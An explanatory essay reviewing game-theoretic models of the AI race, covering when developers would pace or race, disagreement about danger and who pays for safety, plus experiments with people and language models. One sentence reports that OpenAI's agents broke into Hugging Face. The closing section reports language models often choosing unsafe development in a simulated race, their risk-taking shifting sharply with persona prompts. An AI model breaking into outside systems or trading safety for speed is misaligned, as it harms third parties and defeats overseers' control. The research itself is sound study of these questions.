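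Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find the same pattern in a model where one of two countries is bound to develop AGI. The countries choose only whether to accelerate. The first to succeed gets A and the other gets B. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance x of being first, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

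(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a stag hunt if c is larger. Suppose that being first is worth 100, being second is worth 20 and x is 30%. Accelerating always raises a country's chance of being first by 20 percentage points, which is worth 16. If the rival keeps to the normal pace, accelerating also brings on the cost c. If the rival is already accelerating, both countries will pay c anyway. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

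Tan replies to Abraham and colleagues that they describe the situation before a race begins, whereas in his model the race is under way and each side takes the other's acceleration for granted. The dispute is then about a factual question, whether rivals would go ahead regardless, rather than about game theory. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, take no position on what to do if a rival is certain to race, because they think no rival is. They add that a country which races makes its rival more likely to race, so acting on the assumption that a rival will race could make it true. In July 2025 they denied that a race to AGI was under way, citing modest government investment and the number of leading models that anyone could download. This evidence is about the situation at the time and cannot settle what rivals would do closer to AGI.

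Even against a rival that is certain to race, the catastrophe cancels out of a developer's decision completely only if a second racer adds nothing to the danger. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among the limits of their model. Suppose, using the essay's payoffs, that the chance of doom is 20% with one side building and 30% with two. If B builds, A gets −26 by holding off and −27 by building, so A does better by holding off. A second racer could add danger because the loser's system might also escape control, or because a close rival pushes the leader to cut corners. When many developers are already racing, one more probably adds much less danger, so the catastrophe should come closer to cancelling out.

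Waiting can also be worthwhile if it only delays the catastrophe, provided that the time goes into safety. In Tan's model, the chance that a system is safe rises with the time spent on safety research. With a learning rate of 0.2 a year, it is about 80% after eight years and 86% after ten. If AGI is worth 20 and a catastrophe −100, deploying after eight years gives the leader a payoff of about −14.2, while losing to a rival that deploys two years later gives about −13.5. Leaving aside discounting, a country would therefore prefer to let the rival win two years later. But this works only if the rival is unable or unwilling to deploy for two years. Tan accepts that a leader who knows its rival is far behind can wait until deployment is worthwhile in its own right.

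Fear of a shared catastrophe deters cheating more strongly when the race has several rounds. Abraham and colleagues analyse a race in which AGI may arrive in any round and both countries play grim trigger, so if one cheats, the other races from then on. The cheat has a head start only if AGI arrives in the first round, but it bears the cost c whenever AGI arrives. If the countries earn the same along the way whether or not they accelerate, and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the cost needed to deter cheating falls from 16 to 1.6. The threat to race back is believable because the injured country bears c whether or not it retaliates. This effect, which makes a race hard to leave, therefore also helps to prevent one from starting. However, the required cost rises back towards 16 as AGI becomes more likely to arrive in the next round.

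### Developers who disagree about the danger

So far both sides have agreed on how dangerous AI is. Suppose instead that A puts the chance of doom at 20% and B puts it at 5%, with W at 10 and D at −90 for both. A would hold off if B did, but B is in a prisoner's dilemma and builds regardless of what A does. A knows this and builds too. By their own estimates, A can then expect −18 and B −4.5, both worse than the 0 that each would get if both held off.

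In this situation the least worried developer decides the outcome, and the more developers there are, the more likely it is that one of them won't be worried enough to hold off. When any one of several parties can act alone, the most optimistic one tends to act for all of them, a problem Nick Bostrom and two co-authors have called the "unilateralist's curse."

Developers may also agree that AI is dangerous but disagree about whose is more dangerous. Tan shows that the catastrophe then no longer cancels out. In a winner-takes-all race, a country that trusts its own system more than its rival's gains an extra D(π_self − π_rival) by deploying first, where π_self and π_rival are its estimates of the chance that each system is safe. He calls this the "saviour premium". With a sunk cost of 10 and 80% confidence in its own system, the country's threshold depends on the rival as follows.

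| Estimated chance that the rival's system is safe | Deploys if AGI is worth more than (catastrophe costs 50) | Deploys if AGI is worth more than (catastrophe costs 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 6.25 | 0 |
| 80% | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 90% | 18.75 | 25 |

The worse the catastrophe, the more reason a country that distrusts its rival has to hurry. Tan sees this reasoning in several heads of AI companies, who have justified joining the race as a way to keep less careful developers from winning it. The last row shows that fear restrains a country that thinks its rival is more careful, a case Tan does not discuss. This case may be rare, since people who build these systems tend to think well of their own precautions. If each side is confident that it is the safer one, both have an extra reason to race, even though at least one of them is wrong.

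### How much is winning worth?

In every model in this debate, restraint is easier when there is less to win. In the essay, halving W from 10 to 5 lowers the stag-hunt threshold from 10% to about 5%. In Tan's example, guaranteeing the follower a quarter of the value of AGI doubles the deployment threshold from 12.5 to 25, and an equal split removes the race.

Those who favour racing usually assume that the winner would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons to doubt this:

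- AI may improve gradually, so that being one step ahead is never enough. Domination might require a lead of fifteen steps.
- Military strength depends on large numbers of weapons, and better software does not build factories overnight.
- Catching up tends to be cheaper than pushing ahead, and followers can train their models on the output of the leader's.
- AI companies cannot at present keep a determined state from stealing their models.
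- A country that is about to lose everything has a strong motive for sabotage, or even for a military attack.

They also consider an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems so quickly that a small lead becomes a huge one. This could give a country the necessary lead, but it would also make the country more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case it would not have won anything.

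These points make the prize less certain, but some of them also make restraint harder. If theft keeps rivals close behind, for example, a careful developer cannot build the lead that would let it slow down. Developers' beliefs also matter more than the truth, since a country convinced that the winner takes everything will race, or perhaps attack, even if it is mistaken.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present their argument as a series of changes to the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma.

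| Step in the argument | T | R | P | S | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view they oppose | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| A race is more dangerous than its supporters think | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Winning may not bring domination | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Borderline case |
| Cooperation has benefits of its own | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Stag hunt |

They stress that only the order of the numbers matters. But by that measure, neither the danger of a race nor the doubts about the prize are enough here to produce a stag hunt. In the third row, racing still never does worse than pacing, and it does better if the rival races. The stag hunt appears only with the last step, which raises R, so in these tables the case for restraint depends on the benefits of cooperation. The argument would be stronger if the dangers also lowered T, as they do in the essay, because a developer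 that races alone can cause a catastrophe too.

Some leaders may also want to win as much as they fear doom. A reader of the essay objected that the winner might get to shape the whole future by its own values, which could be as good as doom would be bad. Superintelligence might also let an individual leader live for a very long time instead of dying of old age. If the benefit of winning and the harm of doom are equal in size, the threshold is 50%, as Ash supposed. The essay's author replied that few government leaders think about life extension, while heads of AI companies might. The reader expected governments to start thinking about it at about the time they began to take the existential risk seriously, because both follow from believing that superintelligence is possible.

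Growing alarm about AI may not end the race, because C measures the catastrophe relative to the value of winning, and evidence of concern bears only on the catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because experts, governments and the public increasingly worry about losing control of AI. (Two of the seven co-authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.) Leopold Aschenbrenner expects the value of winning to rise along with the fear. He thinks governments that understand AI well enough to fear it will also see that economic and military dominance is at stake. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe his 2024 forecast of AI progress as reportedly influential in Washington.

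The threshold also depends on how each side values the outcome in which nobody builds, which the essay sets at 0. A leader who thinks superintelligence would cure most diseases may count a permanent halt as a loss. If that loss is 5, with W at 10 and D at −90, the threshold rises from 10% to 15%. If both sides expect a pause to lead eventually to a safe system, and value that prospect at 4, the threshold is 6%. Rivals who would reject a permanent ban might therefore still agree to wait until somebody can show that building is safe.

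## Can profit-seeking rivals hold back without an outside enforcer?

Developers who agree to wait until somebody can show that building is safe still need a reason to keep their word. In September 2026, Dario Amodei called on AI companies to "pace the frontier" by slowing down so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several rival companies voiced support. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead. Fudenberg and Koh ask whether companies could slow down without government intervention, purely to protect their own profits. They find that companies could do so if racing is dangerous enough, but that over a range of danger levels the same companies could just as easily race.

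### A race against a moving threshold

In the model, two firms each choose a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability, A, is the sum of its past speeds, so racing for one unit of time adds one unit of capability.

The safety threshold is the highest level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with. It rises at a constant speed g, which is less than 1, whatever the firms do. There is no danger while the more capable firm, the leader, is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any moment, with a hazard λ that is either constant or rises with the leader's distance from the threshold. A disaster is a terminal failure, which permanently ends both firms' profits. Only the leader's capability affects the hazard. If the leader pauses above the threshold, the danger continues until safety research catches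 up.

Until a disaster happens, a firm with capability A₁ and a rival with capability A₂ earns profits at the rate

e^(αA₁ − βA₂)

Here α is the rate at which a firm's own capability raises its profits, and β is the rate at which its rival's capability lowers them. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. The firms discount future profits at a rate r, so a higher r means they are less patient. Development itself costs nothing.

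This example uses α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5. The model has no natural unit of time, but these numbers are easier to picture if one unit is ten years. Racing then raises a firm's own profits by about 20% a year and lowers its rival's by about 10%. If both firms race, their profits grow by about 10% a year, and if both advance with the threshold, by about 5%. The firms discount the future at 30% a year. For simplicity, the example assumes that the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold, so a hazard of 0.9 per decade is about an 8.6% chance of disaster each year.

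### When a leader waits for its rival

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. A firm with the racing strategy always develops at full speed. The pacing strategy depends on the firms' positions:

- If the firms are level and below the threshold, they race up to it.
- If they are level and at the threshold, they advance at speed g, which keeps them safe.
- If they are level and slightly above the threshold, they pause until it catches up.
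- If they are level but far above it, they race.
- A firm that is behind races until it catches up.
- A firm that is ahead either waits for its rival or keeps racing, whichever pays better, given that the rival will race until they are level.

A leader that waits loses its advantage, so it has to expect something in return. Suppose the leader is at the threshold, the hazard is 0.9, and its rival is a year of full-speed work behind. If the leader slows to speed g, the rival catches up in two years, and both then pace forever. Measured in decades of its current profits, this is worth 0.370 to the leader, compared with 0.345 from racing forever, so it waits. With a lead of more than about three years, it would have to wait too long and give up too much, so it would race.

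At a hazard of 0.7, two firms that are level would both gain by pacing, but a leader one year ahead would rather race, even if it were certain its rival would pace after catching up. A big lead can therefore discourage restraint, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' one-shot model it lets the leader be careful.

Firms already far above the threshold may not stop either. At a hazard of 0.9, two evenly matched firms pause only if safety research needs less than about 15 months to catch up. During a pause of that length, they give up growth and still face an 11% chance of disaster. If the wait were longer, they would rather race forever, even though that guarantees an eventual disaster. After about 15 months of racing from the threshold, they would no longer be willing to pause.

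### Three levels of danger

Neither strategy depends on which firm did what in the past. Fudenberg and Koh look for Markov perfect equilibria, in which each firm's choice depends only on the current state of the race and neither firm can gain by changing its strategy, whatever that state is.

Suppose first that both firms pace at the threshold forever. Their profits grow at the rate g(α − β), and there is no danger. For each unit of current profits, this is worth

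1 / (r − g(α − β)) = 1 / (3 − 0.5) = 0.40

or four years of current profits. If both race instead, their profits grow at the faster rate α − β, but the hazard works like extra discounting:

1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

This is 0.345 at a hazard of 0.9 and 0.435 at a hazard of 0.3. Pacing together is at least as good as racing together if the hazard is no smaller than (1 − g)(α − β), the growth that both give up, which is 0.5 in the example.

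Now suppose that the rival is going to race whatever happens. A leader that slows down gives up more growth, because the rival does not slow down in return. Pacing at the threshold costs it (1 − g)α, or 1 in the example, so it gains by slowing down only if the hazard is higher than that. The two cutoffs divide the possible hazards into three regions:

- **Below (1 − g)(α − β)**, racing is an equilibrium, and firms that start level at the threshold do not pace forever in any Markov perfect equilibrium.
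- **Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α**, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- **Above (1 − g)α**, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The table shows one hazard from each region. The fifth column applies when the leader is at the threshold and so far ahead that its rival never catches up.

| Hazard per decade | Chance of disaster per year | Both pace | Both race | Leader paces, distant rival races | Equilibrium strategies |
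|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.0% | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.333 | Racing |
| 0.9 | 8.6% | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.333 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.5 | 13.9% | 0.400 | 0.286 | 0.333 | Pacing |

The middle region, which resembles a stag hunt, has a width of (1 − g)β, so it widens as a firm suffers more from its rival's progress. If β rises from 1 to 1.8, the lower cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.1, because racing together then adds little to either firm's profits. The upper cutoff stays at 1. Fiercer rivalry therefore makes an agreement more valuable but does not make a firm more willing to slow down alone.

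The worst position is just below the upper cutoff, where a race is most dangerous but can still sustain itself. Above the cutoff, the pacing equilibrium is completely safe only if the firms start close enough to the threshold, because firms following the pacing strategy race when they are far above it.

### A slowdown that the rival does not return

The middle region also explains why setting an example may fail. Suppose the leader from before, which is at the threshold and one year ahead with a hazard of 0.9, slows down and lets its rival catch up. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader goes back to racing too, having gained two safe years but lost its lead. Fudenberg and Koh put the value of this path at 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 from racing immediately. A leader that expects its rival to keep racing will therefore not slow down.

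The difference is only about 1.5%, while a successful slowdown would raise the leader's payoff by about 7%. At this hazard, a leader unsure which of the two responses it will get does not need much trust to try. It should slow down if it sees at least a 17% chance that its rival will start pacing after catching up. But at a hazard of 0.7, as before, no amount of trust would be enough to justify slowing down.

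*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by the same two economists, models trust directly. In its model, a firm that stops cannot restart, and each firm suspects that its rival might be a type that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If trust is intermediate, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Since firms with intermediate trust could either stop or race to disaster, their beliefs about each other may matter as much as the danger itself.

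### When the threat of a race keeps the peace

Firms can also base their behaviour on past play, for instance by playing grim trigger. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, as long as the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, permanent pacing can be an equilibrium if and only if it is worth at least as much to each firm as mutual racing. In the example, this gives the same lower cutoff as before, 0.5.

This condition is easier to meet than the one in the ordinary repeated game, where a cheat collected the temptation payoff T for a whole round before its rival could respond. Here the rival sees a change of speed at once and can match it at once. A cheat gains no lead, so cheating only replaces mutual pacing with mutual racing. (The firms find it harder to sustain pacing if they see each other's progress only after a delay.)

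The threat to punish a rival by racing is credible only if the hazard is below the upper limit. In that range, a firm does best to race if its rival always races, so it would carry out the threat. Above the limit it would not, but the firms don't need the threat there because the danger gives them enough reason to pace.

Fudenberg and Koh prove this for a wide range of profit functions, provided that pacing is at least as good as racing both today and at every capability level the firms will later reach. That condition could matter a great deal in practice. Suppose the hazard is 0.9 and the joint benefit of progress, α − β, will jump from 1 to 2 once AI can do most office work. From then on, racing together would be worth 0.526 and pacing together 0.5, so permanent pacing is not an equilibrium even today, when pacing is still better.

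Firms that base their strategies on past behavior can also sustain arrangements that are more profitable than pacing but less safe. If a firm's profits grow fast enough during a risky burst of development (r + λ < α), the two firms can take turns. One races while the other pauses, then they swap, and both race forever if either breaks the pattern. This could happen with a hazard of 0.7 if the firms discounted the future at 12% a year instead of 30%. The firms would be cooperating, but they would expose themselves and everyone else to some risk of disaster in exchange for higher expected profits.

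### What holds in every equilibrium

Because many equilibria are possible, Fudenberg and Koh consider what all subgame perfect equilibria have in common. In these equilibria, firms can use any strategy as long as it remains in their interest after every possible history. If the hazard is below the lower cutoff and r + λ is greater than (α² + β²)/(α − β), two firms that start level at the threshold race forever in every such equilibrium.

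In the example, the second condition requires r + λ to be above 5. At a hazard of 0.3 the sum is only 3.3, so the theorem does not apply. The firms cannot sustain permanent pacing, because each can guarantee itself 0.435 by racing. But the theorem leaves open whether they could sustain some mixture of restraint and racing.

Fudenberg and Koh also put an upper limit on the probability of disaster by any given date. If one firm pauses, its rival could race ahead, but a disaster would end the rival's profits too, so the rival has its own reasons to be careful. The pausing firm can therefore count on a minimum payoff, whatever the rival does. No equilibrium can give it less, which rules out equilibria in which disaster is too likely. The economists then apply the same argument repeatedly. If each firm can count on that minimum at a later stage, it has more to protect at the earlier stage, which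 raises the minimum there too.

The limit applies if r is greater than α and the safety threshold moves at more than half of full speed, so it does not cover the example, where g is exactly 0.5. It can also be very loose. With g at 0.9 and the other numbers unchanged, the paper's formulas give a probability of disaster no lower than under perpetual racing, even at a hazard of 5 per decade, or about a 39% chance each year. The result shows that self-interest can limit the danger in principle, but not that the danger would be small.

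### Faster safety work, greater danger and more patience

Faster safety progress favours pacing because firms give up less growth by keeping to the threshold. When g is 0.5 and the hazard is 0.3, the firms in the example can only race. If g rises to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and pacing becomes an equilibrium alongside racing. If g rises to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and racing is no longer an equilibrium.

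Safety research helps less if the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with distance from the threshold. When the threshold moves almost as fast as the firms (g close to 1), racers pull away from it slowly, so the hazard also grows slowly. Fudenberg and Koh show that racing can then remain an equilibrium however close g comes to 1.

A higher hazard favours pacing because it makes racing worse. Patience has no effect in the constant-hazard example because racing brings both faster growth and more danger from the start, and the balance between them never changes. As a result, r does not appear in either cutoff.

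But if the danger grows as the race goes on, patient firms give more weight to the dangerous later years. Fudenberg and Koh compare such a race with the earlier cases by calculating its effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable. In one of their examples, the hazard rises in proportion to the distance from the threshold, and the effective hazard is 0.9 at a discount rate of 30% a year. With everything else unchanged, it would be 1.12 at a discount rate of 20%, and racing would no longer be an equilibrium. At 100%, it would be 0.33, and the firms could not sustain permanent pacing.

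In Heijnen and Dam's climate model, by contrast, more patience can weaken restraint, because countries can only delay a catastrophe that will come anyway.

### Two firms or many

Fudenberg and Koh prove what firms would do in their model, but they do not estimate α, β, g or the hazard for any real company, so we cannot tell from the theorems which region AI companies are in. In the example, the cutoffs correspond to annual risks of about 5% and 10%, and people who agree that AI is dangerous can easily disagree by more than the gap between those numbers.

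The model also has only two firms. A leader's pause makes everyone safer only until the next firm catches up, and with more firms the next one is likely to be closer. But *Racing to Ruin* has an argument that works for any number of firms. If each can see the others stop, a firm that stops knows that the rest will notice and follow, down to the last one, which also prefers to stop once the danger is high enough. This reasoning relies on that paper's model, in which stopping is irreversible and all danger ends when development ends. A pause reassures rivals less if the firm can start again at any time.

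Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is more pessimistic about larger groups. In this model, each AI lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. In the main scenario, three competing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule that served the labs' joint interests would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. If only one lab slows to the common rule's pace, the others slow only part of the way, and much of the benefit is lost. Each lab also races harder when there are more labs, because it bears a smaller share of the danger it adds.

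Gan assumes the 75%, taking it from a forecasting group's scenario rather than estimating it. More importantly, Gan's labs, unlike the firms in Fudenberg and Koh, choose their research share once and keep to it. They cannot watch a rival and respond, so the threat of a future race cannot hold them back. The model therefore shows how strong the temptation to race might be, but not whether firms that can react to each other would overcome it.

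### Firms that cannot see the threshold or agree on the danger

Firms can pace exactly at the safety threshold only if they know where it is. Real developers don't, and in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments cooperation collapsed once players no longer knew the threshold precisely. Suppose both firms pace at what they think is the threshold but are slightly above it, leaving a hazard of 0.4 per decade. They would face a one in three chance of disaster every decade even if both kept to their agreement. If racing carries a hazard of 0.9 per decade, pacing is still just as good for them as racing, because their choice depends on how much danger racing adds.

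Firms also have to know how quickly safety research makes progress. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) studies how to pace development when they don't. It starts from the judgement of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the chance of catastrophe is 75% at full speed and 40% if regulators required companies to show that their systems were safe. The paper represents such regulation as a 12-month pause at the start. For the pause to reduce the risk that much, each month of safety research would have to reduce all later danger by about 8.3%. Real research could turn out to be much less productive.

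Both firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model also have the same estimate of the hazard. If firm A instead puts it at 0.9 and firm B at 0.3, B races, and A then does better to race too. The less worried firm's choice therefore determines what both firms do, as in the essay's model.

### Who pays for safety?

In the model, safety research advances at speed g at no cost to either firm. If firms had to pay for it, each would have a reason to leave the work to its rival, since both benefit from a higher threshold, and the threshold might rise more slowly. In the example with a hazard of 0.9, permanent pacing is an equilibrium only if g is at least 0.1. If competition slowed safety research below that speed, the equilibrium would disappear, even though racing would be just as dangerous.

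On the other hand, speed and safety compete for the same resources in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, so firms that agreed to slow down could use the spare researchers and chips to move the threshold faster. This would make pacing more attractive than it is in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But the firms would also need to agree on how much safety work each should do, and a rival's contribution to safety may be harder to measure than the capability of its latest system.

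Other simplifications also bias the model, one against pausing and one that may favor it. Development is free in the model, so a firm saves no money by pausing, whereas real developers would save a great deal. The model also assumes that a leader earns more than its rival but never takes the whole market or shuts the rival out for good. If reaching a certain capability would let a leader do that, firms close to it would have a much stronger reason to race than the model's profit formula implies.

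### Do companies count only lost profits?

The firms in the model treat a disaster as the end of their income and nothing more. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to society. A modest amount of concern might be enough. Take the case with a hazard of 0.3, where racing is worth 0.435 and pacing 0.40. If a firm also counted a disaster as a loss worth 2.7 years of its profits at the time, the value of racing would fall to 0.40. With any greater concern, it would prefer mutual pacing. (Fudenberg and Koh think that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, but governments would presumably weigh much more than profits.)

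Some company leaders talk as if more than profits were at stake. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Sam Altman said that developers might have to pace themselves to give society time to prepare for new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But fear of regulation or lawsuits could explain his statement just as well.

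Their statements about each other are a little more informative. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, somebody asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he answered, and Amodei said he would also prefer that. These answers fit the middle region, but they would also fit a prisoner's dilemma.

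Anthropic has gone further, saying in an essay quoted by Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, that it expects it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did so. A company in a stag hunt would follow through, but in a prisoner's dilemma it would do so only if its rivals could see it cheating and respond. Rivals have not yet met Anthropic's condition, so its behavior hasn't shown which game it is in. Fudenberg and Koh's main model assumes that firms can verify each other's progress, since each always knows exactly how capable its rival is.

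## How do people and AI models behave in simulated races?

Real developers have not yet faced that choice, so the closest evidence comes from simulated races. Researchers have watched how often computer programs, paid volunteers, language models and teams of role-players give up safety for speed when they compete. Most of these races don't include a failure that ends the game for everyone, so they are better evidence of how competitors react to each other than of how much they would fear a catastrophe.

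### When developers copy whoever does best

The models so far assume that developers work out their best reply to each other. In evolutionary game theory, players instead follow simple strategies and occasionally copy someone who is doing better, so profitable strategies spread. In 2020 The Anh Han, a computer scientist at Teesside University, and three colleagues published a model of an AI race of this kind. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) restates and extends it.

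Developers compete in pairs for a large prize. One strategy always takes precautions and the other never does. Skipping precautions makes a developer s times as fast, but with probability p it causes a disaster that wipes out everything the developer has earned. Suppose the prize is close enough to matter far more than any income along the way, and count it as 1 per round at normal speed. A safe developer then gets 1/2 against another safe one and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets (1 − p)s against a safe one and half of that against another unsafe one. Two developers are better off if both are safe when

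p > 1 − 1/s

But for safety to spread in a population that is half safe and half unsafe, it has to earn more on average against both types, which requires

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, unsafe development takes over even though everyone would do better without it. Han and his colleagues see a need for regulation in this range.

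When the prize is distant, the problem can reverse, with developers taking more precautions than their joint earnings justify. Income along the way matters more, and customers may refuse a product if they find out that its developer skipped precautions. With a 60% chance of being found out and the paper's other example values, precautions spread at any level of risk, including risks below about 22%, where the developers would jointly earn more by skipping them.

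In the 2020 model, every developer competes equally with every other. Cimpeanu and colleagues instead let a few developers compete with many rivals while most competed with only a few, and unsafe development became much less common. They suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry through a small number of well-connected firms. However, developers can only copy one another if some survive a disaster. In this model, a disaster ruins only the developer that took the risk, so the others can learn from the result.

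### A race between paid volunteers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, turned the model into a game for people. They recruited volunteers online, and 340 completed it. Each played a company in a race against one other. In every round both chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. They then saw each other's choice and collected points:

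| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player plays unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average and nobody knew which would be the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared them. Players who won or tied, but not those who lost, could then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for someone who had played unsafe in every round, and half that for someone who had done so in half the rounds.

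On its own, each round is a deadlock. The order of payoffs is 2.4 > 2 > 1 > 0.6, so two players earn more if both are unsafe than if both are safe. The prize and the risk of a setback can change which choice is better over nine rounds. Two players who are always safe each earn 9 points plus half the prize, for a total of 59. Two who are always unsafe each earn 18 points plus half the prize, or 68 if they avoid a setback, so their expected total is 68 multiplied by the chance of avoiding one. Two safe players therefore do better than two unsafe players if the maximum risk is above 1 − 59/68, or about 13%.

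The kind of dilemma this creates depends on the risk. The next table shows a player's expected earnings if both players choose one action for the whole race. Nobody played the 30% version.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 | Deadlock |
| 30% | 59 | 47.6 | 85.1 | 5.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
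| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |

At 60%, a player would need to be about 68% sure that their rival would play safe before doing the same, compared with 3% at 90%. Players should therefore be far more careful at 90%. Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be at least somewhat more careful.

After the first round, players in both groups chose unsafe development 56% of the time. Their willingness to take risks in an earlier gambling task made no difference. The figure was 64% in the 10% group, but the researchers added that group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference is no longer statistically significant when their analysis accounts for nationality and other characteristics.

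People could also mix safe and unsafe moves, so this doesn't show that they ignored the danger. Against a rival who is always safe, a single unsafe move in nine rounds wins the whole prize. Even at the 90% level, that move carries only a 10% chance of a setback, so it is worth about 99 points, compared with 59 for staying safe. When both players are unsafe about half the time, winning is worth roughly 57 points and losing about 13. Constant recklessness scores badly at the 90% level, but a player still gains by being slightly more reckless than the other.

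### Reacting to a rival

The clearest pattern was that players were more likely to play unsafe if their rival had just done so. The odds were about 2.3 times as high, which could mean a rise in probability from 45% to 65%. People had also tended to reciprocate in the ordinary repeated dilemmas. However, this result came from analyses that the researchers had not planned in advance. In the planned analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the effect was weaker and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

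The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people reckless. After a round in which both players had been safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third in one version of the analysis, but the effect was smaller and not statistically significant in another version that left out each player's first move. For players who had just been unsafe themselves, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. The claim is plausible and the experiment gives a reason to test it, but little reason to believe it.

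Fernández Domingos and Han also tried to explain the results with an evolutionary model that adds two versions of tit for tat, one that starts safe and one that starts unsafe. When players reliably copy success, the model predicts nearly universal unsafe play at 60% and almost none at 90%, which is very different from what people did. The model fits the data only if copying is so unreliable that players adopt a strategy earning ten more points just 52% of the time, approximately. Behavior in the model is then mostly random, so a good fit is weak evidence of which strategies people used.

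A more basic limit is that the setback in the experiment is private. A careful player who loses to a reckless one is safe from the consequences, whereas a careful developer would suffer a terminal failure along with everyone else. If one draw decided the fate of both players, a safe player facing an unsafe rival at the 90% level could expect to keep about 0.5 points instead of 5.4, and the confidence needed to play safe would rise from 3% to 12%. When the setback is private, playing safe is better whatever the rival does once the risk exceeds about 92%, but no level of risk would be high enough if the setback were shared, because the danger cancels out of the decision in the way Tan describes.

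The stakes were also tiny. A player who suffered a setback lost a few pounds at most and still received £2 for taking part. With more at stake, people might take more care to avoid the loss, or they might race harder for the prize.

### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, a larger group that included both researchers repeated the game with language models (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse*). Each of seven models ran 30 races against copies of itself. The table shows how often five of the models chose unsafe development, next to the human figures.

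| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| People (after round 1) | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |

The three Gemini models became more careful as the risk rose, while GPT-5-nano was careful throughout and its choices hardly seemed to depend on the risk. Over the first five rounds, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 played unsafe 22% of the time and its Claude Opus 5 33%. Opus was unsafe in nearly every choice at the 10% risk level and in almost none at 90%, and its overall rate suggests that it was nearly always safe at 60% too. A pair earns the most with this pattern, in which both play unsafe at 10% and safe at the higher levels. But Opus was playing against itself, and being careful is much less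 risky for a player whose rival makes decisions in exactly the same way.

People varied far more than any one model. Pham and colleagues found eleven common patterns in the opening five rounds. All eleven occurred among people, but 95% of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three of them. GPT-5.4-nano acted unsafely about as often as people did, yet it barely reacted to its rival. In a statistical model that predicts each next choice, the rival's last move carried 48% of the weight for people and 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. A study that used GPT-5.4-nano to stand in for human decision-makers would get the rate of unsafe choices about right but miss how people retaliate.

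Pham and colleagues gave some models one of six descriptions of their company's executive, from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Switching from the most cautious description to the most risk-taking one raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among human players, attitude to risk had almost no relationship with how they played. If companies ever let such models make competitive decisions, the wording of the instructions may matter more than the choice of model.

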